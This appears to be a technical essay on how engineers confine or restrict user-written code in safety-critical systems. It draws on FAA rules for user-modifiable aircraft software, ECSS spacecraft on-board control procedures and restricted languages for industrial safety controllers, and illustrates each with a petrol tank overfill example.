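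Copying makes this worse, because a correction to one copy leaves the rest unchanged. In the industrial audit, 109 distinct mistakes appeared 1,832 times, and people had copied some of them from sheet to sheet within a workbook. Fermilab's operators modify existing scripts as well as writing new ones. If the petrol company has four copies of the tank script and an engineer adds a check for a stuck gauge to one, the other three keep the old fault. After a few such changes, a newcomer cannot easily tell which differences between the copies are deliberate.

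### What decides whether an error does harm

Thorne and Collins classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. They found that the type of mistake did not determine how much damage it did. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. After a similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, officials discovered about $330,000 they hadn't expected to have. The damage depended on which decisions relied on the spreadsheet and whether anyone checked the result before acting on it. An error in a ventilation design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, and the finished building needed £16 million of further work before it was safe to open.

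These cases all reached the news, so we cannot tell from them how often errors lead to harm. But Powell and colleagues saw no sign that people take more care when more is at stake. One of the best files they audited scheduled staff for a medical practice, where a mistake would have meant an awkward shift. Some of the files most prone to error calculated tax liabilities of billions of dollars. This was only an impression from 25 files, but it counts against trusting users to recognise which of their tools need checking.

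An independent safeguard therefore protects better than telling engineers to be careful, provided that it covers the relevant harm. The petrol company could fit an overfill trip with its own gauge and valve, and let the engineer write any script on the ordinary controller. If the script left the inlet valve open, the trip would still stop the flow. The trip would not prevent the pressure surge caused by a script that shut the inlet valve during a delivery.

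Bad code can also make overflows more frequent by causing the plant to need the trip more often. Suppose the tank would overflow once in ten years without the trip, and the trip fails once in every hundred times it is needed. The tank then overflows once in a thousand years, which is the most often the company can accept. If operators come to rely on the script, and a sticking gauge makes it leave the valve open once a year, the plant needs the trip eleven times as often and the tank overflows about once in 90 years. The company would have to record every time the trip operates, and look for the cause in the script when the number rises.

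## Confining user-written code: aircraft and spacecraft

Fermilab's radiation interlock protects people whatever an operator's script does, but a bad script can still disturb the rest of the control system. Aircraft and spacecraft engineers confine the code itself. Before seeking approval, the manufacturer decides what users may change and builds a barrier around it. Users can then rewrite the code inside the barrier as often as they like.

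User-written code on an aircraft is called user-modifiable software. On a spacecraft, it consists of on-board control procedures, which are scripts run by an interpreter. User-modifiable software is allowed to do very little, and airlines manage it on their own. Spacecraft scripts can send most of the commands that ground controllers can, so the people who write them face more checks.

### What an airline may change

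Condition monitoring is a typical use. Many airliners record engine temperatures, pressures and vibration in flight and compile reports for maintenance staff, and an airline can often define its own reports. For example, an airline that suspects one type of engine runs too hot while climbing could define a report that records the exhaust temperature every second for a minute whenever it passes a chosen value. If the manufacturer has arranged for such changes, the airline can load the report without asking anyone.

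The FAA set out the conditions in 2003, in chapter 7 of its *Software Approval Guidelines*, after a six-page notice on the same subject (FAA, 1999). The chapter stayed in force until March 2018, and its successors are much shorter.

Under chapter 7, the company seeking approval had to declare in its certification plan that the system would contain modifiable software, describe the barrier around that software, and write the limits and procedures that airlines would follow. The FAA's engineers assessed all this during the original approval and afterwards were to require no "further visibility, review, or approval" of the airline's changes.

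The certified baseline here consists of the fixed software, the barrier and the rules for making changes. Adding a new temperature report changes none of these, which contradicts one premise of the case for a ban, that a user's code alters the baseline.

In return for this freedom, a change had to have no effect on any of the following:

- the aircraft's safety margins
- its operational capabilities
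- the flight crew's workload
- the software that users may not modify
- the protection mechanisms, meaning the parts of the system that stop the user's code from affecting certified code.

The temperature report passes if it goes only to maintenance staff. If the airline made it sound a chime in the cockpit, the code might be just as correct and use just as little memory, but the change would affect pilots' workload because they would have to respond to the chime during a busy climb.

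Software lost its user-modifiable status and needed ordinary design approval if a change affected anything on the list or went outside the approved range of data or equipment performance. The FAA applied this strictly to figures that crews use to work out the aircraft's performance, so changing those figures needed approval even if the display presented them only as advice. Some other changes, such as those to an airline's own operating procedures, could need a separate operational approval.

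### The barrier

The FAA required the protection mechanism to meet the assurance level set by the most severe failure of the whole system, regardless of the level of the user's code. If the mechanism failed, any code the airline had loaded could interfere with the system's most critical function.

This makes the barrier expensive if the user's code shares a system with something critical. A temperature report might matter so little that it rates level E, but if it runs beside level A software, the barrier has to meet level A. A manufacturer can reduce the cost by putting the reports in a system whose worst failure would be minor. The barrier then has to meet only level D. DO-178B, the previous version of the airborne software standard, has 28 objectives for that level.

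The barrier also had to survive any modification or failure of the user's code, and its integrity could not depend on anything the user did. It had to withstand deliberate as well as accidental breaches. A manual telling engineers to leave certain memory addresses alone would not meet these requirements, nor would a password that the airline had to keep secret. The manufacturer also had to supply the only means of changing the modifiable part.

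The container that Rayrole and colleagues propose is one possible barrier. But the FAA wanted to keep user-written code from affecting crew workload and operational capability too, and the container's limits on memory and time cannot do that. Designers would also have to restrict where the code's output can go, for example by not connecting it to the cockpit's alarms.

Part of the barrier may be on the ground, where an airline's engineers might edit reports with a program that prevents changes to any other file. The FAA required developers to build the protective part of such a program to the same high level as the rest of the barrier. It also wanted plans for controlling the program's version, use and modification. Any tool an airline used to make its changes needed tool qualification, the evidence required before anyone relies on a tool's output without checking it separately.

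### What pilots may see

Because pilots may act on what a cockpit display shows, the FAA asked for information from user-modifiable software to be labeled "advisory data only". The label had to come from software that the airline could not modify, because a careless update could otherwise remove it.

The information did not need the label if it had its own operational approval, or if the design made its unapproved status so obvious that pilots were unlikely to confuse it with approved data.

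People can still rely on what they read despite a label, so the FAA also limited advisory information to extra background on the situation. Crews had to be able to verify it from another source on the aircraft, and it could not include anything that might cause more than a minor failure if misleading. Crews were also not to use it in carrying out any operational procedure.

These limits depend partly on how people use the code's output. If an unapproved fuel estimate is right for several months, pilots may start to plan by it, and the barrier cannot detect that. The petrol company's night shift might likewise start to close valves based on an unofficial forecast.

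### Why testing each setting alone is not enough

Many of the changes users want are to settings. If a setting has ten permitted values, the manufacturer can test all ten before approval. But testing each setting separately misses the effects that settings have on one another.

Suppose, for example, that users can set the tank script to start closing the valve three to twelve minutes before the predicted overflow (normally five). They can also set how long the valve takes to close, from one to four minutes (normally two), because closing it more slowly helps avoid pressure surges.

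A tester changes one setting at a time. Starting to close the valve three minutes before the level reaches the limit works, because the valve still closes in two minutes. A four-minute closure also works, because the script still starts five minutes ahead. Each setting passes across its whole range. But if a user chooses both a three-minute warning and a four-minute closure, petrol will still be flowing when the level reaches the limit.

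To rule this out by testing alone, the manufacturer would have to test every combination. If each of n settings has v values, then

number of combinations = vⁿ

The table gives the cost for settings with ten values each, at five minutes a test.

| Settings | Tests, one setting at a time | Time | Tests, all combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
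| 4 | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10,000 | about 35 days |
| 6 | 60 | 5 hours | 1,000,000 | about nine and a half years |

The FAA discussed this in terms of trims, which are values that adjust how equipment behaves. Where several trims might affect safety, it generally did not accept tests of each trim across its range, and noted that in most cases nobody could verify every combination. Instead, it generally required approval of verified sets of values. The manufacturer might test 20 complete sets, which would take 100 minutes, and the airline could use any of those sets but not mix values from different ones.

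Restricting airlines to verified sets of settings removes most of the freedom that made the settings attractive. An airline that picks one of 20 tested and approved sets writes no code. If its needs fall between two sets, it has to go back to the manufacturer.

One way manufacturers can preserve more freedom is to test faster. A simulator that needed a tenth of a second per combination would test all million in about 28 hours. This helps only up to a point, because each further setting multiplies the time by ten, and eight settings would take about 116 days.

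It is usually better to design the settings so that they cannot affect one another. If the six settings form two independent groups of three, the manufacturer needs 1,000 tests for each group, or 2,000 in all, which take about a week at five minutes each. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the settings were independent, but only once. The rule for shutting down aircraft computers in Rayrole and colleagues' example was also easy to check, because the decision about each of the ten computers did not depend on the ratings of the others. If each decision had depended on all ten ratings, there would have been 256¹⁰ cases, more than a trillion trillion, instead of 2,560.

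### What the airline takes on

The FAA held an airline that changed the software responsible for every aspect of the modifiable code and of the tools used to change it, including keeping track of versions, assuring quality and verifying that the code worked. The barrier protects the aircraft from a bad report but does not make the report correct.

If the airline's engineers select the wrong sensor, the report on the left engine will contain temperatures from the right one. The barrier still works, and the flight systems are unaffected. If the airline uses the report only to investigate a suspicion, it loses some time. If it postpones an engine inspection because the temperatures look normal, the report has affected safety through the maintenance department, so the code now advises, in the terms used for the tank.

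An airline that altered the fixed software, the barrier, or the approved tools and procedures violated the aircraft's approved type design, and the authority could then rescind the type certificate. This sanction is severe, but someone has to discover the violation first, and the FAA did not expect to see the airline's changes. In its chapter, the FAA suggested considering a log of modifications, where appropriate, so that the authorities could review them if necessary. A log would also help the airline find reports whose authors had left, a problem that Fermilab has with its scripts.

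### The rules since 2018

In March 2018, the FAA replaced the guidelines with an edition that left out chapters 5 to 16, including the one on user-modifiable software. It said the topics in those chapters either were now covered in two other documents or had been removed, but it did not specify which ones it had removed.

One of those documents is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). This advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, and manufacturers may propose others. It says that developers of user-modifiable software should supply the information that the relevant section of DO-178C calls for, and should build the modifiable part to at least the assurance level assigned to it. The second point appears to stop developers from neglecting the modifiable part because the airline will rewrite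 it anyway. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) makes the same two points for Europe.

Most of the substance is therefore in DO-178C (2011) itself. A guide to its changes, *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), shows that it kept the main arrangement from DO-178B. The manufacturer and the authority must agree on the approach and its limits before the first certification, and changes within those limits need no further review. Developers must build the protection mechanism to the same level as the software that users may not modify, and qualify any tool that forms part of it. DO-178C also puts more emphasis on the possible effects on safety and on giving users all the information they need.

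The circular's two points do not mention advisory labels or verified sets, but a manufacturer that offers several interacting settings still needs some way to show that every permitted combination is safe.

### Why spacecraft carry scripts

Spacecraft operators need to change what the on-board computer does after launch, when nobody can reach it and the ground may be out of contact for hours. They could send a new version of the flight software, but they would have to test the whole of each new version, and a mistake could end the mission. An on-board control procedure is a small program that operators can load, run and replace without changing the rest of the software.

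European missions had used such procedures for about 25 years, each in its own way, before ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry to write shared standards, published *Spacecraft on-board control procedures* (2010). The standard lists uses ranging from single events, such as firing a pyrotechnic device, to routine operations and steering a satellite out of orbit at the end of its life. Engineers can also write procedures to deal with failures that nobody foresaw, or to work around a software fault without waiting for a new release. The petrol company's engineer wanted the tank script for much the same reason.

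The language has variables, arithmetic, branches and loops. A script can send commands and can wait for a particular time, condition or event. ECSS relies on checks before the script leaves the ground and on limits that the interpreter imposes in flight, whereas some safety controllers restrict the language itself.

### Checking a script on the ground

A procedure has a main part and up to four optional parts. One declares the variables, and another sets preconditions that must be met before the main part can run. A confirmation part then checks whether the procedure achieved its goal, and a contingency part handles anything that goes wrong during the procedure.

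If the petrol company's engineer wrote the tank script in this form, the preconditions could require that a delivery is in progress and that the gauge reading has changed in the last few minutes. The main part would make the forecast and close the valve. The confirmation part would read the valve's position switch, and the contingency part would sound an alarm if the valve had not moved. The engineer could still overlook the possibility of a stuck gauge, but this structure gives them an obvious place to deal with one.

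ECSS requires a program on the ground to check each script. The program tests whether the script follows the language's grammar and whether the commands and measurements it names exist in the project's database, so a mistyped name usually fails. It also checks which other procedures the script calls and whether the script stays within its limits, which can include its size, its use of memory and processor time, and how often it may read a measurement or send a command. A script that polled a sensor too often would fail on the ground, before it could slow down the spacecraft's computer.

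Engineers must also be able to predict how much memory a procedure will need and the longest time it could take. The time is hard to predict because the language must allow loops that continue for as long as some condition holds, and no program can work out in general whether such a loop will end. Authors therefore have to limit the loops themselves, for instance by counting repetitions, and the language must let them set a time limit on every wait.

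After these checks, engineers run the script in a test environment that represents the spacecraft realistically. They can step through it one statement at a time, simulate events and the responses to commands, and check which branches their tests have covered.

The last protection before loading is a checksum, a number calculated from the code and used to detect changes in it. The program that translates the script for flight generates the checksum, and the interpreter verifies it when loading the procedure. If the checksum does not match the code, the interpreter rejects the procedure and reports the failure. This detects damage during transmission or storage, but not mistakes already in the script when the engineer translated it. ECSS leaves protection against tampering to separate security measures.

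### Limits in flight

The interpreter is part of the certified flight software and runs every procedure. Under the ECSS standard, it must keep procedures out of memory that does not belong to them, prevent a fault in one procedure from spreading to another, and keep its own resource use below a fixed maximum. It also receives a guaranteed minimum of processor time, so that busy flight software cannot stop the procedures from running.

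For procedures that operators write after launch, ECSS also requires that the resources available to each one not depend on how many others are running. If a project allows eight at once and reserves 2% of the processor for each, the eight can never use more than 16% in total, and a ninth cannot start. When only one is running, the time reserved for the other seven is wasted, but an author can write a procedure without knowing what else will be on board. Engineers can also include the full 16% in their original tests of the flight software.

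Operators can suspend and resume a procedure, stop it or abort it. An abort takes effect at once, while a stop can wait for the end of a step, a group of statements that belong together. If a step switches a heater on, waits and switches it off, stopping at the end of the step avoids leaving the heater on.

If a procedure divides by zero or reads past the end of a list, and has no instructions for handling the error, the interpreter must abort it and report to the ground. The rest of the software keeps running. In the tank example, if a stuck gauge made the forecast divide by zero, aborting the script would protect the controller but leave the inlet valve open. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what state the equipment should be in when its script is aborted. In an example from ECSS, when the interpreter can no longer support the running procedures, their contingency routines put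 the devices they control into a default state.

### Application procedures and operations procedures

ECSS divides procedures into two classes. Application procedures provide part of the spacecraft's basic functions, so its design depends on them. Operations procedures are for operating a spacecraft that is already complete without them. A procedure's class determines whether engineers must include it in the spacecraft's qualification, which demonstrates that the design meets its requirements.

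| | Application procedures | Operations procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Controlling the battery or temperature | Carrying out a routine or emergency sequence that controllers would otherwise run from the ground |
| Qualification | As a complete set, with the spacecraft | None, so engineers can write them after launch |
| Development | Normal software process, from requirements to code | Same process as for procedures that controllers follow on the ground |
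| Commands | Can include some that the ground cannot send, such as direct access to the on-board data bus | Normally only those that the ground can send |
| Isolation from other software | Project may relax it in return for more validation | High level mandatory |

As the last row shows, the less the interpreter isolates a procedure, the more work engineers must do to show that it is correct. Application procedures can have weaker isolation because engineers test them as thoroughly as the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers do not qualify operations procedures, so the interpreter has to contain any faults in them.

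Only operations procedures clearly fit the adapted policy, because operators can add new ones without having the spacecraft approved again. Application procedures resemble ordinary certified software but are easier to replace. Engineers can update them after launch, though the procedures remain part of the qualified design.

A procedure can become more important than its class suggests. Suppose a battery charger develops a fault in orbit, and an operations engineer writes a procedure to switch it off before it overheats. After a year of daily use, the spacecraft depends on the procedure as much as on anything engineers qualified before launch. ECSS asks for special attention to critical procedures of either class, but someone at the control centre has to recognise that this one has become critical.

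Operators also keep some control over what runs. A single authority must approve decisions to run operations procedures, partly so that two procedures do not use the same equipment at the same time. The isolation rules could not prevent that conflict, because each procedure might be within its own limits.

ECSS regards core flight software as better suited than scripts to complex functions and to those that sustain survival mode, in which a spacecraft can remain safe for a set time without help from the ground. It also lists reasons to leave a task to ground controllers, whose procedures take less effort to develop and update and who can respond to situations that no script anticipated.

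### Why the two arrangements differ

An airline may make changes to an aircraft system only if the system's requirements provide for user changes, and the changes must not affect safety margins. On spacecraft, by contrast, a script must be able to request anything that the ground can command unless the project has specifically excluded it. A faulty operations procedure could therefore point an antenna away from Earth or use up fuel.

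The most obvious reason is that airliners carry passengers, while most spacecraft are uncrewed. Another is that ground controllers can already send these commands, so a script gives its author few new powers. It does change when the spacecraft receives the commands, and it removes the chance to intervene between them. An airline's maintenance engineers, however, have no authority to fly the aircraft, so a report that could move a control surface would give them a new power.

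Under the aviation rules, the petrol company's script could not close the valve, because closing it affects the plant's safety margins. The script could show its forecast with a label, but operators could not use the forecast in their procedure for stopping a delivery, even though the engineer wrote the script for that purpose. Under the spacecraft rules, the script could close the valve, because an operator in the control room can already do that. The engineer would first have to get the script through the checks and persuade whoever approves its use.

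The aviation rules protect better against unforeseen mistakes, because they allow only user-written code that cannot affect safety, even when it is wrong. They also rule out most of the tools that users in earlier sections wanted. The spacecraft arrangement allows those tools, but safety then depends partly on whether each script is correct.

### When a permitted command is wrong

Both arrangements prevent user-written code from interfering with certified code, but they are much weaker against code that sends a permitted command at the wrong time or with the wrong value. For example, a script that sets a heater's target to 80 °C instead of 8 °C stays within every limit on its resources. ECSS acknowledges this weakness in a note to its rule that faults must not spread from procedures to the flight software. The rule covers faults that affect memory, processor time and the interpreter itself,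 but excludes "an incorrect value written to an onboard parameter".

Aviation mostly avoids the problem by not letting the user's code command anything important. The problem returns when people rely on the code's output, as with the temperatures from the wrong engine, or when certified software acts on a value that the user supplied, as with the mistyped "above 5" rule in Rayrole and colleagues' example.

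One remedy is to make the certified software check the data it receives. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C added a requirement for reviewers to confirm that software can protect itself from erroneous inputs when it exchanges data with a component of a lower assurance level. The FAA's engineers are supposed to judge whether that protection is adequate.

In the tank example, certified code could reject any request to close a valve unless that valve's tank was receiving a delivery and its level was above 8 m. If the engineer mistyped the valve's identifier and the script tried to close the inlet of a tank at 3 m, the certified code would reject the request. It would not reject a request caused by a false spike in the right tank's gauge, because it would use the same false reading. A second gauge would help detect the false reading.

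Stricter checks leave less for the user to decide. If the certified code calculated the time to overflow, it could catch nearly every wrong request, but then the company would not need the script. The check is most useful when it is much simpler than the code it checks, as a minimum level is simpler than a forecast.

Checking a script's requests cannot help when the script fails to send a request. If a stuck gauge gives the script a false reading, the script sends nothing for the certified code to check, so the tank would still need its independent overfill trip.

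## Restricting the language in which users write

The overfill trip that protects the petrol tank from a bad script is also a program, and on an industrial safety controller the plant or its contractor usually writes it. A barrier like the ones on aircraft would not help, because the user's code is the safety function and the barrier would have nothing more critical to protect.

Industry therefore limits what the user can write. A language with few operations makes some mistakes impossible and makes it practical to test for many others.

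### The controller and its program

The manufacturer supplies the hardware, the firmware, the programming environment and a library of function blocks, which are ready-made pieces of logic such as timers. A certifier assesses these against IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems. The plant's engineers then connect the blocks into an application program, such as one that closes a tank's inlet valve when the tank is too full.

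*Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, a paper by Germinario, Fernández and Blanco of CERN, compares a fail-safe Siemens controller with an ordinary one. The fail-safe model breaks down slightly more often, on average once in 24.5 years instead of 27.7, because it is more complex. But fail-safe controllers test themselves as they run, and no more than 1% of their failures are both dangerous and undetected. At that rate, the fail-safe Siemens model would have such a failure no more than once in about 2,450 years.

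Germinario and colleagues point out that the self-tests do not cover the user's program. If the engineer types 9.8 m instead of 9.0 m as the safe limit, the controller will keep comparing the level with 9.8 m without a fault. IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, likewise notes in *Programming systems for safety controls* (2015) that a safety controller executes the program whether or not the program contains errors. Redundancy doesn't help either, since two processors running the same wrong program will produce the same wrong result.

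The application program is therefore subject to other rules, which come from IEC 61511 in the process industry and from IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machinery. According to Germinario and colleagues, IEC 61511 requires that engineers can trace the program back to the safety requirements specification, the document that states what each safety function must do. The program should be modular and testable, its structure should match the hardware's, and each safety function should be as simple as possible.

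IEC 61511 also restricts the language in which users write. Engineers may use a fixed program language, in which they can do little more than enter settings, or a limited variability language, in which they combine predefined functions. To use a full variability language, meaning a general-purpose one such as C or Java, they must follow the software part of IEC 61508, the standard that the controller's manufacturer follows.

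### What the language leaves out

A trade magazine article, Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?*, lists the operations that safety controllers typically allow: AND, OR, NOT, set, reset, and basic timers and counters. Controllers often also restrict third-party libraries. Engineers mostly program them with ladder diagrams, which look like wiring diagrams for relays, or with function block diagrams, which show boxes joined by lines. Some accept a text language but may limit it to simple operations.

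Several familiar tools of ordinary programming are usually missing, and each could cause a particular kind of trouble in a safety controller.

One restricted feature is the loop that runs until some condition holds. A safety controller works in cycles, reading its inputs, running the whole program and setting its outputs many times a minute. If the program contained a loop that waited for a tank's inlet valve to close, and the valve jammed, the cycle would never finish and the controller would stop checking the other tanks. At best, a separate timer would run out and shut down the whole plant. Without such loops, the engineer has to write code that checks the valve once per cycle and starts an alarm timer, so the rest of the program keeps running.

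Another is the pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. A program that writes through a wrong pointer can change something unrelated, such as the safe limit of another tank. The fault then appears far from its cause, and testing the faulty part by itself may not reveal it.

Dynamic memory, which a program requests while it runs, can run out long after testing ends. If the tank script saved a four-byte level reading every five seconds and never deleted any, it would fill 10 megabytes in just under five months, and a week of tests would not reveal the problem. If the language requires the engineer to reserve a fixed amount of memory in advance, say for the last 12 readings, the script has to overwrite the oldest reading each time and can't run out of memory.

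Safety controllers also tend to leave out floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle decimals. Control Design puts it among the instructions that are complex or non-deterministic. The results are normally repeatable on any given controller, so a better reason for leaving it out is that rounding makes them hard to predict. Adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly more or slightly less than 1, depending on the precision, so a safety trip that compares the sum with exactly 1 may or may not activate.

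The overflow forecast can do without decimals. The engineer can measure in whole millimetres and, if the controller offers whole-number multiplication, can avoid the division too:

close the valve if (safe limit − level) ≤ 5 × rise in the last minute

At 8.9 m, with the level rising 20 mm a minute, both sides equal 100 mm and the valve starts to close with five minutes left, as before. The restricted language prevents the program from crashing by dividing by zero, but a stuck gauge still leaves the valve open and causes an overflow.

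Whole numbers also introduce errors. If the gauge reports only whole centimetres and the program compares readings ten seconds apart, the level will have risen by a third of a centimetre between readings. Two comparisons out of three will show no rise, and the third will show a full centimetre, which implies 6 cm a minute, three times the true rate. The engineer has to know to compare readings at least a minute apart.

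### Thirty-two tests

The overfill trip needs none of this arithmetic. Suppose it has three switches near the top of the tank, each of which reports either "high" or "not high". If at least two report "high", the program closes the inlet valve. Requiring two out of three means that one broken switch can neither prevent a trip nor stop a delivery needlessly. The program then keeps the valve closed, even if the level falls, until someone presses a reset button. Engineers call this a latch. The whole program is one rule, which the controller applies in every cycle:

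tripped = (at least two switches high) or (already tripped and reset not pressed)

The rule depends on four binary inputs (the three switches and the reset button) and one stored bit that records whether the trip has already operated. These five bits have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the right result is clear for each.

| Switches reporting high | Already tripped | Reset pressed | Valve | Cases |
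|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Yes or no | Yes or no | Closed | 16 |
| None or one | Yes | No | Stays closed | 4 |
| None or one | Yes | Yes | May open | 4 |
| None or one | No | Yes or no | May open | 8 |

An engineer could test all 32 cases in an hour. However long the trip stays in service, it only goes through a sequence of these cases, so a program that passes them all will always follow the rule.

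That conclusion holds only if nothing else affects the result, and the language matters most when checking this. In a function block diagram, the tester can see every input and that only one block stores anything. The same 32 tests would prove much less about a C program, which might contain a counter that changes its behaviour on the thousandth cycle. To rule that out, the tester would have to read the code, which is less reliable than counting the blocks in a diagram.

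Complete testing catches mistakes that a quick trial would miss. Suppose the engineer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes:

tripped = (at least two switches high or already tripped) and reset not pressed

Someone doing a quick trial would probably raise the level, check that the valve closes, lower the level, press reset and check that the trip clears. Those steps all work, but pressing reset while the tank is too full now opens the valve. The complete test would show this fault in eight of its 32 cases.

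The number of cases grows quickly when the inputs are measurements. If three gauges replace the switches, and each can send 65,536 different values, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations with the reset button and the stored bit. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 35,000 years. Keeping the parts independent solves this, as it did for the aircraft settings. If the program first compares each gauge with the limit and passes on only "high" or "not high", the engineer can test each comparison over all 65,536 values and then run the same 32 cases. Those 196,640 tests would take a little over three minutes.

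A script that reads a file and calls a network service has no comparable list. A one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, a number with 2,467 digits. The file might also be missing, locked or half written, and the service might answer late, twice or never. Good testers cover typical examples of each. But if a supplier later changed the format of the shipping schedule, the script would behave differently even though nobody had edited it.

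### Generating the program from a table

Real safety programs are mostly simple logic like this, but there can be a great deal of it, and Germinario and colleagues observe that the difficulty lies in the amount. An engineer slowly turns a long specification into ladder diagrams and is likely to make mistakes.

CERN's engineers have written a tool to do the translation. The specification is a cause-and-effect matrix, a table with a row for each cause, usually a sensor, and a column for each effect, usually a valve, motor or alarm. Each cell shows how that cause contributes to that effect. For the two-out-of-three vote, an engineer would put switches 1 and 2 in one group, 1 and 3 in another, and 2 and 3 in a third. The effect occurs when every switch in at least one group is active. The matrix is meant for logic without memory, so the latch and reset would have to be specified another way.

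The team tried the tool on a safety system that protects a test facility for superconducting magnets. Its specification has more than 350 variables in 19 matrices, and a programmer had previously translated all of it by hand. The tool produced 19 function blocks, which CERN plans to use in a future upgrade. Germinario and colleagues say that generating code dramatically reduces errors, which is plausible, but they give no error counts for the handwritten or the generated code.

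A tool that writes safety code can put the same mistake into every program. Certifying the tool would have been expensive, so the CERN engineers check its output instead. They also use the same matrix to generate test cases and formal properties, which are precise statements about what the program must always or never do. A separate program called PLCverif then checks the ladder diagram against these properties. This check does not depend on how the diagram was produced, so engineers could also apply it to code written by a person or a language model.

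The check cannot detect that the engineer has put the wrong switch in a group, because the generated program, its tests and its formal properties will all contain the same error and be consistent with one another.

### A language for air traffic controllers

Ladder diagrams suit people who know electrical wiring. *Vizir* (Conversy, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) presents a graphical language for air traffic controllers, built on what they know, such as runways, taxiways and aircraft. The language resembles the operational language that CENA's researchers had wanted for trajectories, but it is for automating movements at an airport.

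Vizir combines visual programming with areas on the airport map and events that happen there. For example, a controller might draw an area around a taxiway crossing and have the system hold service vehicles whenever an aircraft enters it. Conversy and colleagues worked with air traffic controllers to identify the language's requirements and design its features.

The work was part of a European research project that ran from 2016 to 2018 and is officially summarized in CORDIS's *Take Control*. The project studied how a controller could apply a strategy, or switch to another when conditions changed. It did not aim to invent better algorithms for routing aircraft or ordering departures. The team visited Malta International Airport to study its layout, tower and procedures, and based traffic scenarios on what they saw. They then built a prototype and an early simulation in which controllers could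 adjust the automation.

Its main argument for letting controllers write and test the rules themselves is that this removes a translation step. Normally someone turns the controllers' needs into functional requirements, and programmers turn those into code. Each step can lose part of the meaning, and controllers may not find out until the finished system behaves oddly. CERN's tool removes a later step, from requirement to code.

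Vizir also has explicit constructs for human control. The project gave particular attention to the moments when automation returns control to a person, and one of its design guidelines is to make the automation's current state and future behaviour visible. A controller who takes over a crossing needs to know which vehicles the system is holding and which it was about to release. The Fermilab operator who forgot an alarm bypass had no such display.

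The evaluation consisted of two workshops, one with tower controllers from Malta and one with outside airport specialists. Both groups were positive. They thought the automation could help controllers cope with particular situations and make traffic more efficient, and they suggested further uses. But these were opinions about whether the approach was acceptable and suitable, and even an expert's opinion is weak evidence of how often a controller's program would be wrong. Spreadsheet developers tend to be confident too. The project rated its own maturity at technology readiness level 1, the lowest of nine, so Vizir is a long way from directing real aircraft.

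### An expert's core and a user's interface

Another way to restrict users is to have an expert write the difficult part in an ordinary programming language and give users only a set of safe operations to call. Baron and Girard built such a tool, GenBuild, and described it in *Bringing Robustness to End-User Programming* (2001). The paper reappeared online in 2026, but it comes from an IEEE symposium held in September 2001 and describes the software of that time.

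In GenBuild, the expert writes a functional core, for example in C++, and attaches conditions to each function. In its tic-tac-toe example, one function returns the contents of a given square. Its precondition is that the row and column are both between 1 and 3, and its result must be 0 for an empty square, 1 for the first player or 2 for the second.

GenBuild reads these conditions from the expert's file and creates a window with a button for every function. A user with little or no programming experience can press the buttons to try out the core, and the tool checks the precondition before each call. The user then designs a screen from shapes, labels and buttons and connects them to the functions. Some of this is done by demonstration: when the user drags a piece onto a square, the tool prompts them to choose whether to record that action and which function it should call.

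For the petrol tank, the expert might write a function that closes an inlet valve. Its precondition would be the earlier check on the script's requests, that a delivery is in progress and the level is above 8 m. Operators could then design their own screens around the function, and the tool would show them which requests they can make.

Restricting the language doesn't stop the user from connecting the wrong button. Suppose tanks 3 and 4 are both above 8 m and receiving petrol, and the button marked "Tank 3" closes the valve of tank 4. The precondition for closing that valve is true, so the wrong valve closes. GenBuild uses colour to show which functions the screen uses, which helps a user who has left one out. If two buttons are swapped, both functions are still in use, so the colours look normal.

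Baron and Girard call their work a first stage. They had built one small example, a tic-tac-toe game with a single screen, and they report no trial with users. They hoped to move on to process control and to prove the core correct with a formal method. The example does at least show that a tool can enforce an expert's conditions on an interface the expert has never seen.

### When users outgrow the language

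The usual objection to restricted languages is that users soon want something the language cannot express. They then ask for a way to bypass the restriction, and once they have it, the restriction has little effect.

Baron and Girard saw this in two tools for making games, The Games Factory and Game Maker. Both gave users a fixed set of events and actions. Users who needed more had to add code in an ordinary programming language, and nobody validated that code for safety. Adding even one block that can run any program to a restricted language lets users put their whole program inside that block, and the 32-case test then no longer covers anything.

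IEC 61511 already gives engineers a controlled way out of a restricted language. They may use a full variability language if they meet the stricter requirements of IEC 61508, but few plants could do that for a single tank. It is more practical for an expert to write the missing function once, state its preconditions and get it approved as a new block. Users can then connect it like any other block. If several plants want a block that measures the rate of rise and reports a stuck gauge, the manufacturer can spread the cost of approval over all of them.

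This brings back part of the problem with a ban, because users have to wait for the block. In the meantime they can rearrange the blocks they already have, and they need the expert only for something new. It would help to keep a list of requests the language could not meet. The manufacturer could use it to decide which blocks to write next, and a long list would be a sign to the plant that its engineers may be building the missing functions in spreadsheets.

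Users can also run more ambitious code, such as the forecast, on the ordinary controller, with the trip as a separate safeguard. A fixed set of blocks is unlikely to satisfy people like Fermilab's operators, whose problems keep changing. The restricted language is better kept for functions that must work every time and rarely change.

If the rules do not fit an unusual situation, an airport tower controller can suspend them and direct the traffic in person, provided there is time to understand what is happening. There may not be time when a tank is about to overflow, so an overfill trip has to handle unusual cases on its own.

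### A correct program for the wrong requirement

Every check described so far compares the program with a statement of what it should do. If that statement is wrong, a program that matches it will do the wrong thing, and restricting the language will not reveal the error.

The overfill trip's specification did not mention repairs, although someone had to decide how the trip should behave during them. If a technician removes one of the three switches and the disconnected input reads "not high", the trip needs both remaining switches to work, so a single fault can stop it from operating. If the disconnected input reads "high", either remaining switch can trip the valve, which is safer but will interrupt more deliveries. The program uses the same rule in both cases and passes all 32 tests.

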